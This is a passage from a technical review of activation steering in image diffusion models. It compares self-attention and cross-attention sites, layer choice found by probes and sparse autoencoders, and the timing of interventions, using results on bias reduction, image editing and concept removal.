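Zaleska and colleagues distinguish between prompts that specify a person's gender and prompts that don't, a distinction earlier localization work had mostly ignored. If the prompt contains the word "woman", the cross-attention layers can use that word. If it is only "a photo of a person", the gender has to come from the random starting noise. The researchers hypothesize that self-attention determines which gender appears. Early in generation, one region may faintly resemble a hairstyle and another lipstick, and self-attention lets the regions influence each other until they are consistent.

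If that is right, prompt swapping is a poor way to find the layers responsible, because it puts the missing word into the prompt. The researchers instead generated pictures from neutral prompts and labeled them with an outside classifier. They then averaged each layer's activations over the picture and used about 3,000 samples to train a linear probe for every layer and denoising step. The search took around 14 minutes on a large CPU server.

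Probes trained on activations just after self-attention were generally more accurate than those trained just after cross-attention, and both kinds did best around the middle block. For each attribute, the researchers steered two to four of the best self-attention layers. Every set included the self-attention layer in the bottleneck, and nearly all the other chosen layers were in the second up block. The search therefore largely confirmed the usual site and added a few nearby layers.

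They then steered the same blocks after one module or the other, and also tried fine-tuning each kind of layer. The table gives Fairness Discrepancy, so lower is better:

| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steered after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steered after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuned cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
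| Fine-tuned self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

With two genders and an even target, 0.365 corresponds to a 76/24 split and 0.085 to a 56/44 split. Steering for gender also damaged the images nearly equally at the two locations. Similarity to the unsteered pictures (CLIP-I) was 0.863 after cross-attention and 0.856 after self-attention, and FID was 118 in both cases. The damage was less equal for race, where steering after self-attention raised FID to 129.5, compared with 120.3 after cross-attention.

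The experiment supports a weaker claim than Zaleska and colleagues' conclusion that self-attention is the true locus of these decisions. As with attention heads in language models, much of self-attention's advantage may come from a cleaner vector, because each vector comes from a probe on its own module's activations but both take effect at almost the same point in the network. Some may also come from steering strength, because all the vectors have length 1 but the two modules' outputs may differ in length.

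A module that is good to steer isn't necessarily the one to retrain. Fine-tuning worked better on self-attention for gender but on cross-attention for age and race. None of these results is impressive. The best one for gender still corresponds to about 83% of pictures showing one gender, and fine-tuning self-attention left the age mix slightly worse than before. One possible reason for the reversal is the training data, which paired pictures made from "a face of a young doctor" with the caption "a face of a doctor". This teaches the model a new meaning for a caption, and captions enter through cross-attention. But this doesn't explain the gender result.

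Choosing particular layers also made little difference to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning cross-attention layers picked by prompt swapping gave a lower Fairness Discrepancy than fine-tuning random layers, by 0.027 for gender, 0.034 for age and 0.052 for race.

### Are stated and unstated attributes really handled differently?

To test the distinction, Zaleska and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a picture of a man came from the prompt "a photo of a man" or "a photo of a person". They did the same for seven other attributes. Accuracy on new pictures ranged from 57% for sad people to 89% for younger people, while guessing would give 50%. They conclude that the model uses distinct mechanisms in the two cases.

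This doesn't follow, because the two runs receive different text, and different text leaves traces in the activations even if a single mechanism settles the person's gender. A better test is to use a vector learned in one case on the other, and this works. At the same layers and strength, gender bias fell to 0.089 with vectors from neutral prompts and to 0.087 with vectors from explicit prompts. The paper's headline figures for gender are identical to those of the explicit version.

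Vectors from the neutral prompts did keep pictures closer to the originals, with a CLIP-I of 0.883 compared with 0.850. This is probably because wording such as "a lady with soft lighting" brings in more than gender. The distinction therefore helps in building a cleaner vector, but it is still unclear whether it also separates two parts of the network.

### What the wrong layers cost in SDXL

SDXL has 70 self-attention layers, which makes a poor choice easier. Given the prompt "a photo of the USA president", it usually draws Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. Zaleska and colleagues steered 100 such pictures toward Obama with three sets of layers:

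| Layers steered | Steered successfully | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the best probes | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

The random layers kept the pictures closest to the originals, but this is expected because they changed fewer pictures. The three sets were never compared at equal success, so the table doesn't directly show which does the least damage for a given effect.

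We can roughly correct for this, because for small changes the loss in cosine similarity grows with the square of the push. Pushing the random layers about 1.25 times as hard would increase their loss from 0.068 to 0.107, the same as for the chosen layers. If success rose in proportion to the push, it would reach 64%, still well short of 83%, so the probes probably did find better layers. But success rates can rise faster than that, and some of the unsteered pictures presumably showed Obama already, so only measuring success over a range of strengths would answer the question. The researchers show such a range in pictures but give no numbers. In those pictures, steering random layers, low-scoring layers or all the layers spoils the image at lower strengths than steering the chosen ones.

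The result for all 70 layers is hard to compare with the result for 20 because each layer received its own push, which made the total push much larger. In language models, lowering the strength per layer prevented most of the damage from steering many layers, and it might do so here too. The eight-point lead over the chosen layers is also uncertain because it is based on only 100 pictures.

Steering at a layer with a low probe score can damage the image, not just fail to change it. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers compared example pictures steered at the three layers with the best probes and the three with the worst. Steering at the best three made the wanted change and preserved the rest of the picture, while steering at the worst three introduced severe artifacts. The vector at a layer with a low probe score is mostly noise, but the later layers still process it.

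### Composition, detail and style in SDXL Turbo

The best block also depends on what one wants to change. Surkov and colleagues picked the four of SDXL Turbo's 11 transformer blocks with the largest impact and trained sparse autoencoders on the updates these blocks make to the image. They then switched single features on and off by hand during image generation.

Features in the down block mostly changed the picture's composition. Those in the first up block after the bottleneck changed local details, if the detail suited its surroundings, and those in the next up block changed color, texture and style. The bottleneck's role was less clear, but it seemed to hold more abstract information, and interventions there had less effect.

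The skip connections could explain why SDXL Turbo's bottleneck responds less to steering than its neighbors, although the bottleneck might also do less in this model. A smaller grid can't be the reason, because all four blocks work on a 16-by-16 grid.

To measure these roles, Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench, a benchmark of 296 prompt pairs in nine categories of edit. The prompts in a pair differ in one respect, for example a pig in one and a bunny in the other. The model draws both pictures from the same starting noise, and a segmentation tool marks the pig and the bunny. The researchers then score each autoencoder feature by

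γ = s_source / Σ s_source − s_target / Σ s_target,

where s is the feature's average activation inside the marked region and the sums run over all features. A feature that makes up 6% of the total activation in the source picture and 1% in the target has γ = 0.05. The features with the highest scores are the ones to transfer from the source run into the target run.

The ranking covers all four blocks at once, so counting the selected features by block shows where the features for each kind of edit come from. The "detail" block supplied the most features for changing, adding or deleting an object and for changing content or pose. The "style" block supplied the most for changing color, material, background and style. Few selected features came from the bottleneck or the composition block.

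These counts don't measure the effect of editing one block alone, and they are misleading for the composition block, whose features had a strong effect when edited by hand. In RIEBench, both pictures start from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, so their compositions are already alike and there is little to transfer. A researcher who ranked blocks by these counts would discard one of the more powerful ones.

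RIEBench measures results when features from all four blocks are changed together. For the same amount of change to the original picture, autoencoder features brought it closer to the edited prompt than single neurons or plain activation differences did, in every category except deleting objects, where the unwanted object often reappeared somewhere else. Plain activation differences were still highly effective, and they need no autoencoder.

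### Where to steer a diffusion transformer

A diffusion transformer has no bottleneck, and FLUX.1 has no separate cross-attention module either, since text and image tokens share one attention operation. In *SHIFT*, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) steered the text stream in the 19 blocks of FLUX.1 that keep text and image apart. They computed vectors from the average difference in activations between prompts with and without an unwanted concept, then subtracted them while the model ran. They had to choose whether to subtract the vectors from the output of the attention operation or from the output of the whole block.

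They use simple algebra to argue for steering the block output. Suppose the text stream is a single number. With the neutral prompt, it enters a block at 2 and the block adds 1, giving 3. With the other prompt, it enters at 5 and the block adds 3, giving 8. Changing what the block adds in the first case from 1 to 3 gives 2 + 3 = 5, which is still 3 too low because the streams already differed by 3 before the block. Adding the difference between the two outputs, 8 − 3 = 5, to the first output gives 3 + 5 = 8.

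The algebra concerns which difference to measure, not where to add it, since adding 5 to what the block contributes would also give 8. It also covers only one block. Konovalova and colleagues steer all 19, and their vectors overlap because each contains the whole accumulated difference. They limit the overshoot by rescaling each token's activation to its original length after adding each vector.

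Their experiments are more persuasive because the comparison is at nearly equal efficacy. The first column counts nudity detections in pictures from 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The other two measure damage to pictures from ordinary captions.

| FLUX.1-schnell | Nudity detections | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 612 | 31.6 | 31.59 |
| Attention output, weaker | 122 | 33.9 | 31.22 |
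| Attention output, stronger | 97 | 34.5 | 31.09 |
| Block output, weaker | 112 | 32.1 | 31.42 |
| Block output, stronger | 85 | 32.3 | 31.18 |

At each level, steering the block output removed more nudity and did less damage than steering attention. The size of the gap is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives an FID of 68.7 for what appears to be the weaker attention setting. Steering the block output also did less damage when the researchers removed the cartoon dog Snoopy. Steering at either site lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy from 28.0 to just under 19. But attention steering changed pictures of five other subjects, such as Pikachu and ordinary dogs, more than block-output steering did, with an average FID from the originals of 59 for attention and 43 for the block output.

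None of this shows which of the 19 blocks is best, since Konovalova and colleagues steered them all. They also measured how well a linear classifier could detect each of eight concepts at each block. Their score, ROC-AUC, is the chance that the classifier ranks a random example with the concept above one without it. Averaged over the concepts, it was 0.99 at block 17 and 0.88 at block 18. Someone choosing a block by how well concepts can be detected in its text stream would therefore rank block 18 near the bottom, although Butt and colleagues had found that its contribution to the image stream matters. For Snoopy, the score was 1.00 at every block, so it can't be used to choose between them.

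Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, compared layers in two other diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. Their comparison covers the quality of sparse autoencoders trained at five depths. These are the results for one type of autoencoder on SANA-Sprint, where coverage is the share of sampled features that respond to enough different pictures for a person to see what they represent:

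| Layer | Variance explained | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 18.5% |
| 8 | 98.1% | 46.7% |
| 14 | 96.5% | 75.0% |
| 20 | 90.9% | 97.8% |
| 26 | 85.4% | 99.5% |

The two measures rank the layers in opposite orders, and they can differ widely for a single autoencoder. One at layer 2 of Nitro explained 99.97% of the variance while using 1.5% of its features. Neither measure predicts steering success by itself, and Xu and colleagues ran their steering benchmark only at layer 14.

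The choice of feature at that one layer mattered a good deal. To make a dress red, the researchers could search for the feature that best matched "red dress" or the one that best matched the difference between "red dress" and "dress". Over 1,000 edits, searching by the difference raised the average gain by 40% in SANA-Sprint and 11% in Nitro. Wang and colleagues saw a larger effect in their ImageNet U-Net. A vector from a trained classifier produced a kuvasz, a large white dog, in 30.5% of pictures, compared with 6.2% for a vector from average differences at the same block.

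Xu and colleagues also measured how much the rest of a picture changes when only one region needs changing. In SANA-Sprint, rewriting the prompt to ask for the new attribute gave an LPIPS distance of 0.393 outside the target region. Adding the full activation difference only at the positions inside the region produced about the same gain there and reduced the outside distance to 0.147. In Nitro, the outside distance fell from 0.290 to 0.060, but the gain also fell by a fifth. The researchers picked the best strength for each picture after seeing the result, so results in ordinary use would be somewhat worse.

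The remaining results for transformers show that steering works but give little evidence about which layers are best. Zaleska and colleagues steered the image stream at ten probe-selected layers of FLUX.1, which raised the share of women from 61% to 98%, or the share of men from 39% to 95%. Wang and colleagues steered two or three blocks between 12 and 20 in SiT-XL/2, a transformer with 28 blocks. Average accuracy on four ImageNet classes was 61.3%, compared with 12.9% for the pixel correction alone. They used different blocks for different classes and left a systematic search to future work.

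### When to steer

The same layers run again at every denoising step, so an intervention in a diffusion model also has a place in time. Wang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10, this time without the pixel correction. Generation took 100 steps:

| Steps steered | Pictures of the requested class |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 94.3% |
| First 50 | 24.2% |
| Last 50 | 90.2% |
| Last 30 | 75.6% |
| Last 20 | 60.8% |
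| Last 10 | 35.2% |

Probes could already predict the final class from activations in the early, noisy steps, so the model probably doesn't settle on a class late. The vector is a more likely cause. Wang and colleagues learned it from real pictures with only a little noise added, and a direction that separates two classes at low noise may not separate them at high noise.

They work this out for a simplified case in which two classes have the same covariance Σ and their averages differ by δ. At noise level σ, the direction that best separates the classes is

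v ∝ (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹ δ.

For example, each activation might consist of two numbers with variances 16 and 1, and the averages might differ by (1, 1). Without noise, v is proportional to (1/16, 1), so it points almost entirely along the second, less variable number. At σ = 1, v is proportional to (1/17, 1/2), and its cosine similarity with the noiseless direction is 0.998. At σ = 10, v is proportional to (1/116, 1/101), which weights the two numbers almost equally, and the similarity drops to 0.79. One vector can therefore work across a range of similar noise levels but fits poorly far outside it. Directions measured inside the U-Net behaved the same way.

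Early steps can still determine the class if the intervention suits them. A stronger version of the pixel correction, which acts only at high noise, reached 80% accuracy by itself. But its image quality was much worse, with an FID of 120, compared with 40 for activation steering alone.

Zaleska and colleagues found that not steering the first 15 steps preserved the picture's layout, which the early steps establish. They normally used a separate vector for each step, but a single vector built from five steps worked about as well for steering gender and was ten times faster to compute.

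In the text stream of FLUX.1, the early steps matter most. Konovalova and colleagues computed their vectors only at the first step and reused them at every later one, which worked as well as computing new vectors each time. For the 28-step version of the model, this cut the time per prompt from 13.3 seconds to 0.6. They cite work on the four-step version that attributes 89.9% of the influence on the output to text-stream features at the first step and 5.4% to those at the last. A push to the text stream at the last step would therefore probably do little, although in the CIFAR-10 model late pushes to image activations produced most of the effect.

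Surkov and colleagues point out that multi-step models tend to fix the layout first, then the content, and finally material and style. SDXL Turbo can generate an image in a single denoising step, which leaves no choice of when to steer, but they see a similar order from one block to the next.
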